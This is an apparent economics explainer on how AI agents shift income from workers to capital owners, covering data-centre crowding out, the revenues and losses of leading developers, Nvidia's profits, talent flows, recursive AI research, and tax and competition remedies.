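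This probably explains part of the corporate profit boom. Hindustan Times reports that domestic profits before tax reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. These profits may not last. Jason Draho of the bank UBS thinks very profitable companies such as Nvidia could face more competition in the years ahead, and that politicians would push back if workers' share kept falling sharply.

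### Krugman's argument about data centres

Workers could lose from AI even if agents never replaced them, because the money spent on data centres might have equipped workers elsewhere. Krugman makes this argument in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, an October 2026 post, using figures from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. A large AI training campus costs about 8.2 billion dollars and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about 700,000 dollars of buildings, machines and other fixed assets, so the same money spent in other industries would support more than 10,000 jobs.

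Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than 10 trillion dollars on data centres through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have if invested elsewhere. He expects lower demand for labour to push wages down, rather than unemployment to rise by ten million. He says he has become much more pessimistic since June, when he doubted that AI would hurt workers much.

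The argument depends on data centres taking investment away from other uses. Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else*, says this happens mainly through interest rates. When an economy is close to full employment, companies that want to borrow more have to compete for the available savings, and rates rise. The increase hurts builders of houses and factories most. If rates go from 5 to 7 percent, the annual cost of owning a warehouse that loses 2.5 percent of its value a year rises from 7.5 to 9.5 percent of its price, an increase of about 27 percent. The annual cost of owning a chip that loses 30 percent a year rises from 35 to 37 percent of its price, an increase of about 6 percent. Higher rates may therefore stop the warehouse from being built without stopping the data centre.

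Krugman's evidence is that since the start of 2023, American investment in information technology and software has risen relative to GDP while all other business investment has fallen. Both rose in the 1990s technology boom, mostly because money flowed in from abroad, and he sees no such inflow now. Data centres also use scarce electricity and memory chips, which raises costs for car and computer makers.

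The timing supports Krugman, but other things also discouraged investment in those years. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Noah Smith's reply on Noahpinion to an earlier Krugman post, describes tariffs that the government kept announcing and withdrawing, and deportations that removed construction workers. Either could have stopped a company from building a factory. The amounts don't match closely either. Naked Science's *Лауреат Нобелевской премии по экономике выяснил, что бум нейросетей ворует инвестиции* (2026), a Russian popular-science article, reports that construction fell by 120 billion dollars outside AI and rose by only 51 billion for AI. Krugman would answer that most AI spending goes on equipment and software. Investment in that broader category reached an annual rate of 1,646 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1,375 billion a year earlier, according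 to Barrow's *L'intelligenza artificiale si sta mangiando il resto dell'economia?*. But the category also includes a lot of ordinary office technology.

Smith also disputes the claim that workers gain little. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, especially in the trades that build data centres, and construction wages have risen faster than the national average this year. Goldman Sachs estimates that the boom will need 500,000 more construction and trades workers by 2030. Local governments can tax data centres, and Loudoun County in Virginia has spent the revenue on schools, libraries and roads.

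Krugman accepts that construction brings temporary jobs. How much they help workers as a group depends on what the builders would otherwise be doing. If they would have been unemployed, the boom adds to total pay. If they would have been building houses, it mostly moves them between sites, though competition for them raises their wages. Smith thinks tariffs and political chaos would have caused a slump without AI spending, which implies there were workers to spare. High interest rates and inflation fit Krugman's view better, and the weak job figures fit Smith's.

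Even if data centres crowd out other investment dollar for dollar, wages fall by less than the figure of ten million jobs suggests. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so equipment for ten million of them is about 6 percent of the total. If capital receives 40 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, losing that equipment lowers wages by about 2.5 percent and leaves the labour share outside data centres unchanged. If the elasticity is 0.5, which is closer to most estimates, wages fall by about 5 percent and that labour share falls by about 1.6 points. The claims handler on 80,000 dollars would lose between 2,000 and 4,000 dollars a year.

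This calculation assumes that the data centres produce nothing workers could use. If agents made the remaining workers more productive, as economists who believe in bottleneck tasks expect, wages could recover some or all of the loss. But very little of what the data centres earn would go to the people who run them. Even at 150,000 dollars each, 100 employees would cost 15 million dollars a year, less than 0.2 percent of what the campus cost to build.

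### Who receives what workers lose

One percent of American national income was about $256 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. If that much moved from pay to shareholders, the average worker would lose about $1,600 a year. If companies paid all of it out to the country's roughly 130 million households in proportion to the shares they held in 2023, the average household in the wealthiest 1 percent would receive about $106,000 a year, and the average household in the poorer half would receive about $40.

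In practice companies keep some of their profits, and part of the rest goes to foreign investors and to the government as tax.

Billionaires worldwide held 19.7 trillion dollars, up from 15.8 trillion a year earlier, according to figures from the bank UBS cited in *The Billionaires Won* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece. UBS counted 3,302 billionaires, and Americans held 44 percent of the wealth. The figures don't separate AI from other sources of wealth, and part of the increase may come from people who became billionaires during the year.

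American wealth was already highly concentrated when the AI boom began. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks the United States of the 1950s and 1960s, with its progressive taxes and strict competition policy, would have contained much of the damage from AI. He expects today's inequality to make that damage worse, because rich people can use their political influence to protect their gains.

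So far, the shift in income fits the forecast of gains for owners in general better than the forecast of gains for a few AI developers. Profits have risen across large companies, while Anthropic was still operating at a loss in the first half of 2026. The biggest profits from AI have gone to suppliers such as Nvidia, which earn money whether or not agents replace workers.

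## Whether the leading developers can keep their lead and their profits

A frontier developer can collect the income that workers lose only if it stays ahead of its rivals and earns more than it spends on staying ahead. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, and both companies still had operating losses.

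### How quickly the lead changes hands

In June, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but suggested the lead could be short-lived, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that in late October Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several of the standard benchmarks used to compare models. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

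Sales also respond to which model is best. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled for a while because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Still, 47 percent in three months is very fast, and OpenAI's revenue grew by only slightly more that quarter, about 50 percent.

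A developer can stay ahead for years even if each of its models is the best for only a few months. Suppose rivals need four months to match a new model, and each model costs $8 billion to develop. A developer that releases a model every four months always has the best one, but it must earn an extra $2 billion a month from being ahead to cover the cost. If rivals catch up in two months, each model must earn an extra $4 billion a month while it leads. The faster rivals catch up, the more it costs to stay ahead, and at some point the lead is no longer worth it.

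A single failed training run could also give a rival the lead for months. Anthropic tells investors that it can't guarantee the success of any given run, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

### How reliable the revenue figures are

Anthropic's accounts are much better evidence than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus with audited full-year accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. Its operating loss in 2025 was $8.1 billion, including $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $1.76 for every dollar of revenue.

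OpenAI is still private, and its audited 2025 accounts became public when the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from an investor presentation. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* cites documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with the matter.

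The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 30 percent of these sales, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue after their cut would have been about $14.4 billion instead of $17 billion, still far more than OpenAI's $10 billion.

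A run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is less reliable than either company's quarterly accounts because one unusually good month can inflate it. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026). That rise of about 14 percent roughly matched the third quarter's monthly pace, so growth had neither recovered nor slowed further.

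OpenAI's run rate is less certain. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company put it at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI projected $70 billion for the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the earlier figure was that projection or a current run rate.

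These figures are not market shares, because they leave out Google, Microsoft and the many companies that run open-weight models. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products in a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 businesses spent that much, up from 950 a year earlier. But many of them may also pay OpenAI or Google, and a customer that already uses two developers can easily move work from one to the other.

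The biggest customers also have some bargaining power. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That averages nearly $1.7 billion each, enough for a customer to demand a discount or pay to move its software to another developer's model.

### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a finished job

Developers mostly charge by the token, but businesses want finished jobs, and the price per token can fall while the bill per job rises. Suppose an old agent uses a million tokens on each insurance claim, at $2 per million, and gets half of the claims wrong. A new agent costs $1 per million tokens but uses five million per claim, because it checks its own work, and it gets a tenth of the claims wrong. The insurer's bill rises from $2 to $5 per claim. But if each mistake takes $30 worth of a person's time, the full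 cost of a claim falls from $17 to $8.

All three numbers in this example are correct, and they support different arguments. The developer seems to be losing its power to charge if we look at the price of a token, but its bill for the same claim has more than doubled. The insurer cares about the full cost, and at $5 a claim the developer has received only part of what the insurer saved.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much falling prices cost a developer. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47. The reductions came to about 3.4 percent of what Anthropic would otherwise have charged, or roughly 13 percent a year if they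 continued at that pace.

That is much slower than the fall in the price of a given quality of model, probably because customers keep moving to newer models. A business that has already switched to a better model doesn't pay less when an old one becomes cheap to match. The $600 million also leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper Anthropic model or took their work elsewhere.

OpenAI has cut prices to win customers back. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing and data entry, at half the price of two of its other models. According to The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that earlier price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage and that more cuts might follow.

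Agents could also replace large numbers of clerks in invoice processing and data entry. If developers compete hardest on price for this kind of work, their customers will keep most of the money that used to pay the clerks.

### What is left after paying for compute

Anthropic's revenue grew in every quarter of 2026, but its operating profit didn't. The table gives its results in billions of dollars. First-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The adjusted margin excludes pay in shares and charitable donations.

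| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted margin | −13% | +19% | +15% |

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company blames the third-quarter loss on $5 billion of compute bought under short-term agreements and on $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash in the quarter.

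The short-term compute is an example of a rent passing from a developer to its suppliers. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Deutscher, but demand exceeded its plans and it had to pay a premium to serve customers. The operating loss was about 11 percent of what this compute cost, so Anthropic would have made a small profit if its suppliers had charged 12 percent less.

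Anthropic expects its costs to fall as cheaper long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity. In comments published by Periodista Digital, Pedro Santa Cruz of the broker Freedom24 suggests checking whether compute still takes the same share of revenue once the cheaper capacity arrives. If it does, falling prices are offsetting the savings. He compares Anthropic to nineteenth-century American railways, which had borrowed at fixed rates while prices fell. After the panic of 1893, a quarter of the country's track went into receivership.

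The comparison is reasonable because Anthropic's obligations are large and mostly fixed. Of the roughly $900 billion it had committed by its November filing, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion it owes under its seven main infrastructure contracts.

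MarketWatch's figures, from a slightly earlier filing, put the payments due for Anthropic's compute at $447.5 billion through the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average about $116 billion a year. For compute to take half of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need sales of about $230 billion a year, nearly three times its October run rate. At its recent growth rate it would get there in less than a year, but the company tells investors it doesn't expect to keep growing at comparable rates. Some of the payments will buy equipment that lasts for years, so the cost in its accounts each year will differ from the cash it pays out.

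Anthropic generated about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 after paying for equipment, according to Tully, and held more than $130 billion at the end of June. But it spent only $482 million on equipment in those six months because it rented nearly all its compute. It now plans to buy chips for data centres that other companies run, and eventually to build its own, so it will need far more money before it receives any revenue from them.

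OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Jin. At that rate, it would need about $44 billion a year from investors or lenders. Its adjusted margin improved from −150 to −109 percent, but it still spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5 percent of its weekly users. Serving the rest is an expense that a developer selling mainly to businesses avoids, although OpenAI has begun to recover some of it through advertising.

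### Where the profits are going

Nvidia's profit in one quarter was more than the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its sales were $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion for data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table compares the companies' latest quarters, with Nvidia's profit shown after tax and the developers' losses shown as operating losses.

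| | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$1.09 |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$0.03 |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | +$65.3 billion | +$0.56 |

By a rough calculation, at most about 35 cents of each dollar that customers paid Anthropic in the third quarter could have become gross profit (sales minus the cost of making the product) for a chip maker. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar on compute and infrastructure. Tully writes that chips and other gear make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so if Anthropic's suppliers had charged only what their data centres cost them, 46 cents would have paid for equipment. The 35-cent limit assumes that they bought all of this equipment from Nvidia, whose gross margin was 74.8 percent.

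The actual figure is lower because cloud companies add their own profit and pay for electricity, and because Anthropic also uses chips that Google designed with Broadcom. Contracts with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments, according to Deutscher. Even half the upper limit would be far more than Anthropic made.

Nvidia's profits may not last either. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre sales, and several of them design their own chips. Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion three months earlier, an increase it attributes mainly to long-term agreements to buy memory chips. If developers stopped buying, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't sell. Its excess profits therefore depend on how long the shortage lasts, and memory makers can now take some of them.

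Cloud companies can also profit from a developer by owning part of it. Amazon paid $6.2 billion for Anthropic convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and they were worth about $108.6 billion by the end of June, according to Santa Cruz. Anthropic's recorded loss on these notes is a gain for Amazon. Amazon also receives payments for compute whether or not Anthropic uses it, so if Anthropic fails to keep its lead, Amazon will lose on the shares but still have a claim to be paid.

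Investors nevertheless expect developers to become very profitable. Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers puts the company's value at that price at $1.8 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue. For that value to be no more than 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $72 billion a year, nearly as much as its entire October revenue run rate.

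Share prices also depend on investors' mood. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.1 to $1.3 trillion a month later. Technology shares had fallen in between, but the company itself had changed much less than its valuation. At the offer price, the seven founders' shares, about 10 percent of the company, were worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A few people can therefore become extremely rich because investors expect profits to last, before anyone knows whether they will.

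### Researchers and what they take with them

A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, which five years later was selling more than OpenAI. A lead is hard to protect when researchers can take what they know to a rival. But if most researchers move among the same few employers, the leading companies may change places without anyone else catching up.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, using a database of about 535 million employment records. They followed people who left an AI job for another company in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of companies that hired the most of these people took 55.8 percent of them in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. For other jobs the share stayed near 83 percent, so AI hiring was becoming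 more like hiring in general.

AI workers are unusually likely to join companies that have already hired many AI workers. Li and colleagues estimated how a company's past hires affect its future ones. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires attracted slightly more than twice as many new ones, and in Southeast Asia about 2.4 times as many. For other jobs, the figure was slightly below two everywhere. The US figure for AI jobs is only slightly above two, but over many years even a small excess favours companies that are already large.

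Yet the leading group changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how central they were in the movement of workers, and counted the top tenth as the core. In the United States, 72.6 percent of companies in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5 percent in the core for other jobs. At those rates, if none of the companies that dropped out came back, about a fifth of the AI core would remain after five years, compared with about three fifths of the core for other jobs.

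This turnover is weaker evidence against concentration than it looks. The American network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so the core contained more than 200, including Walmart and JPMorgan Chase. A company near the bottom of that group can drop out without affecting the top five, which were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. The data also stop in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic had grown into large employers.

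Frontier developers don't need many employees. Anthropic had 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. At its October run rate, that is about $15 million of annual revenue per employee. A rival could learn most of what the company knows by hiring away only a few hundred of them.

### Models that only some customers can use

Developers can protect a lead by not selling their best model to everyone. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are variants of the same underlying model, according to Observer, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. It placed similar limits on Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's stated reason is safety, and a model that is very good at finding security flaws is dangerous if misused.

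Restricting access to a model has commercial effects, whatever the reason for it. Rivals can't easily train their own models on its answers, so they may take longer to catch up. Outsiders also can't test it freely, so public rankings may understate the leaders' advantage. But the developer loses sales and gives competitors time to release something as good.

The vetted customers gain an advantage over businesses that can't get the model. This matters most in the contests Smith describes on Noahpinion, where a bank's defences have to match the attackers' tools. He adds that defenders would still have to pay the leading developers even if attackers gave up because they couldn't get the best models. An insurer that only wants to settle claims probably loses little by using the public variant of the same model.

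### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer could turn a short lead into a lasting one if its models did much of the work of building their successors. Deutscher reports that Anthropic expects its models will soon be able to "dramatically" accelerate AI development, and that it is considering whether to require people to review and approve some research tasks that its models now do automatically.

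Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a bet that the company can "close the loop", so that AI improves AI. He thinks this is its core business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect its present lead to be enough. The prospectus gives the company's own expectations and is meant to sell shares, although the law also gives Anthropic reasons not to make false claims in it.

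Such a loop keeps accelerating if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose a year of research by agents makes a developer's software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many agents and research goes twice as fast. The next doubling takes more work because the easiest improvements are gone. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than 7. In principle, the developer would complete every later doubling within four years of starting.

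If the next doubling requires three times as much work instead, it takes 18 months, and the one after that takes 27. Progress slows even though the agents keep getting better. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. A developer's accounts show neither the speedup nor the increase in work.

Real research also includes work that agents don't speed up, so doubling the number of agents won't double its pace. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, if coding were half of the cost of AI research and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, unlimited free coding would raise research output by only about 35 percent. The next doubling in the example would then take 12 × 1.5 / 1.35, or about 13 months, which is longer than the first.

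At ordinary software companies, reviewers became the bottleneck in a study by He and colleagues, and releases rose far less than coding in one by Demirer and colleagues. These results give some reason for caution, but AI laboratories may find it easier to automate their reviews because they can often test directly whether a new model is better than the old one.

Agents can propose those tests quickly, but the developer still needs chips to run them, and chips may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Financial Express reports that Anthropic warns investors it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately if it can't get enough compute or misdirects what it has. In the third quarter of 2026, it was already paying a premium for capacity. Chips running experiments can't serve customers at the same time, so a developer that sped up its research this way would also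 give up revenue.

### Faster progress and the gap between firms

Even if AI speeds up research, the leader won't necessarily pull further ahead. Suppose it is one step ahead of its closest rival, and each takes four months per step. If agents make both four times as fast, the leader is still one step ahead, but the rival matches each new model after one month instead of four. The leader has less time to charge a premium before an equal model appears. To recover $8 billion in development costs, it would have to earn an extra $8 billion in that one month.

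If only the leader gets faster, however, it completes twelve steps in a year while its rival completes three, and its lead grows from one step to ten. Whether this happens depends mainly on whether the rival can get research tools nearly as good as the leader's. The rival can buy them if the leader sells them, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, or build its own if it is only a few months behind. A leader that kept its best research model to itself would stop rivals from buying it, but would lose the revenue that pays for its compute.

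A rival with more chips could also make up for weaker agents by running more of them and testing more of their ideas. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it competes for compute with some of the world's richest technology companies, many of which develop their own models and have their own data centres. Google has all of these advantages. If compute limits research more than ideas do, using agents to speed up AI research could help the company with the most chips overtake the company with the best model.

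There is no sign yet that the loop is widening the gap. Before the models of late 2026 came out, Ramez Naam observed that no developer had turned a lead into faster progress, and those models still overtook one another within weeks. But a lead could be growing unseen, because developers may be using unreleased models internally, or because the loop may have begun too recently to have much effect on the models now on sale.

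Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't do this alone, and the reason is that its lead is short. If rivals are four months behind and keep their pace, a developer that halved its pace would lose its lead within eight months and still owe its suppliers tens of billions of dollars for the year.

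## Whether taxes, shared ownership or competition law could offset the concentration

Which policy would help depends on who receives the income that workers lose. Competition law could stop a developer from charging an insurer 79,000 dollars a year for an agent that costs 3,000 to run. It wouldn't help the displaced claims handler if the insurer's shareholders kept the savings. Only taxes or shared ownership could pass those savings on to the handler. A tax on AI use might slow the replacement of workers, but it would also make agents more expensive for the customers who benefit from them.

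### Keeping developers from dominating

Korinek and Vipra propose a remedy for each force that could tip the market towards a few developers. If a developer's lead comes from its data, governments could create public datasets for training or make companies share theirs. If customers stay because switching is a nuisance, common API standards would make switching easier. In the earlier lock-in example, cutting the insurer's switching cost from 5,000 dollars a year to 1,000 would lower the highest price a developer could charge for an agent from about 8,000 to about 4,000.

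Their remedy for AI that speeds up AI research is more drastic. Governments could require developers to share research results and ensure that outsiders quickly get access to the leaders' most capable tools. That would also reduce the reward for developing a better model first. If developers can't earn back the cost of a new model during a shorter lead, they will train fewer of them.

Developers that sell finished products as well as access to their models need different rules. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from American public utility law, which requires that similar customers pay the same price for similar services. Under such a rule, a developer couldn't give one bank early access to a model and make its competitors wait, or favour its own coding tool over its customers' tools. A regulator would have to check service quality as well as price, since slower answers can hurt a rival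 as much as higher prices. If it also capped prices, it would have to cap usage fees and access fees together, because the supplier in Athey and Scott Morton's economic model raises one when a regulator limits the other.

Korinek and Vipra also want stronger powers to block takeovers before they happen, because a start-up cannot recover its secrets afterwards. They would extend this scrutiny to investments and exclusive contracts between cloud companies and developers. Small firms that use agents could also get direct help, such as the adoption subsidy of about 3 percent that Firooz and colleagues calculated.

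Remedies that promote competition conflict with other goals. The European Union's privacy law restricts transfers of data between firms, which protects users but may also protect the firms that already have the most data. Publishing strong models helps competition, but Korinek and Vipra think publication would stop being feasible if the models became dangerous enough, and they accept that competition might then have to give way to safety. The EU also risks driving developers away, since none of the four leading laboratories in 2024 was an EU company, and both Google and Anthropic released early models there later than elsewhere.

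### Taxing AI use and compute

A token tax is a charge on each use of a generative AI model, and who pays it depends on how hard developers compete. If competition has pushed the price of a claims-handling agent down to 3,000 dollars a year, a 20 percent tax adds 600 dollars, which the insurer or its policyholders pay. The agent still costs over 76,000 dollars a year less than a claims handler, so the tax doesn't bring any jobs back. That would take a tax of about 77,000 dollars per agent, which would wipe out customers' savings. But a developer with no comparable rival that already charges 79,000 dollars would have to pay nearly all of the tax out of its profit, because the insurer would go back to hiring people if the developer added the tax to its price.

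Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare this tax with most of the other proposals for sharing the gains. They expect income from AI to be more unequal than income from capital, which is already more unequal than wages, because training is expensive and because software can spread almost instantly to all the available hardware, which favours whoever has the best software. Their expectation is an assumption about the future. The best figure they give is Trammell and Patel's for share ownership, which covers listed companies of every kind, not only AI firms.

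If Growiec and colleagues are right, a token tax that funds equal cash payments could at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital would, unless developers avoid it by manipulating the price of AI. In their model, the effect then fades because production needs hardware as well as instructions. Once AI software is abundant, income goes to whatever is still scarce, which is human work if some essential tasks still need people, and otherwise chips and robots. Either way, software's share of income falls towards zero, leaving almost nothing to tax. However, the model leaves out market power, and a developer far ahead of its rivals could keep charging for software that costs almost nothing to run.

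A tax on compute and robots should last longer, because that is where the income is expected to go. Under a plan by Larsen and co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, countries would agree to cap the total number of robots and the total amount of compute. Governments would auction permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax because they would have to pay before they built anything. The cap would also slow the replacement of workers and the growth that comes with it.

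Taxes on land and electricity are harder to dodge, since land can't move and meters already record electricity use. But natural resources earn only a small share of income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to take a long time to grow much, so these taxes can't raise much revenue on their own.

### Taxing the people whose pay rises

A government could also tax the workers who gain from AI and give the money to those who lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) calculates how high such a tax would have to be. In their model, people build AI, and it replaces some workers while raising demand for others, such as engineers. Nobody uses AI until its productivity passes a lower threshold. Above an upper threshold, it has replaced every substitutable worker outside the AI industry.

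In the model, those workers all move into building AI, for example by checking its output, so none of them become unemployed. Their wages then start rising again with the rest of the economy. Most claims handlers seem unlikely to find such work, and Jackson and Kanik accept that the AI industry may never employ a large share of workers. If only engineers can build AI, the economy never reaches the upper threshold and the other workers' wages keep falling.

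The table applies their formulas to that harsher case. It assumes equal numbers of claims handlers and engineers, who are equally important to production and all earn $80,000 when firms start using AI.

| AI's productivity compared with the start | Claims handler's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax on engineers that keeps handlers at 80,000 | Tax on engineers that gives both the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
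| 4 times | 40,000 | 160,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 times | 26,700 | 240,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 times | 20,000 | 320,000 | 19% | 47% |

Protecting the handlers' old income requires a tax that peaks at 25 percent and then falls, because the engineers' pay grows faster than the handlers' losses. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising towards 50 percent. To set the rate, a government therefore has to decide whether it is insuring people against losses or promising them a share of the growth.

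Neither tax reduces output in the model, because everyone works the same amount whatever the tax. Real engineers could work less, move abroad or take their pay in a form that is taxed less. Jackson and Kanik say the same logic applies to owners of chips, energy and land if AI production depends on those instead. These owners can also move some of their assets.

In this model, retraining doesn't narrow the wage gap between engineers and claims handlers while AI is still spreading. If some handlers become engineers, engineers' wages fall, which makes AI cheaper to build, so the remaining handlers' wages fall in proportion. The handlers who retrain still gain.

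The best tax also depends on whether developers compete. In the model, a single developer holds back supply to keep its price up, so handlers' wages fall by less, but there is less income to share. With the same settings as in the table, the developer's profit covers the handlers' losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start. Until then, the government has to tax engineers too. A partial tax on the profit doesn't change the developer's price, because the same price maximizes profit before and after the tax. A price cap, or a tax on the whole profit, would restore the competitive outcome. With the right transfers, every group of workers would then be better off than under the monopoly. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether monopoly profits would have paid for better AI.

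Today's AI developers appear to be at an early stage. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in the third quarter of 2026, so a tax on profits would have raised nothing from them but billions from Nvidia.

### Taxing capital

If the gains from AI go to owners of capital in general, a tax on AI developers would miss most of those gains. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it. A flat tax would slow the growth of every fortune, but families that saved more would still pull away from the rest. A tax in one country would encourage owners to move their capital abroad.

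*Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025) describes a steep wealth tax, drawing on Piketty's book *Capital and Ideology*, that would apply to a person's total net worth, with no exemptions, at rates from 0 to 90 percent. For the accompanying income tax, it cites the precedent of the top rate in the United States, which was between 80 and 90 percent for much of the period from 1930 to 1980. The better-known proposal is a 2 percent tax on billionaires' wealth. That tax takes 40 percent of the return on a fortune earning 5 percent a year, but only 10 percent of the return on one earning 20 percent. It would therefore take a much smaller share of returns if automation raised them as Trammell and Patel expect, whereas a tax on capital income would keep pace with them.

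Albrecht objects that taxing capital will hurt workers as long as they still contribute to production. A tax discourages investment until machines are scarce enough to earn savers' minimum return after tax, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

A tax on the return to machines can leave workers worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Suppose savers want 4 percent a year after tax and depreciation, machines lose 5 percent of their value each year, capital receives 40 percent of income, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 1. A 50 percent tax on the return after depreciation means machines have to earn 13 percent before tax and depreciation instead of 9. The stock of machines eventually falls by 46 percent and wages fall by 22 percent. The tax raises about 10 percent of the original output, but workers lose wages worth 13 percent of it.

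This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4 percent. If they kept most of their money invested at a lower return, owners would pay more of the tax. The result also takes years to appear, because a tax can't undo saving that people have already done. The central dilemma in Hemel's (2024) *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* is that governments can tax existing fortunes with little immediate harm to the economy, but savers may then expect them to do it again. A much-cited theorem puts the best capital tax at zero before anyone has decided how much to save, but real governments tax people who have already made some of those decisions and still have others to make.

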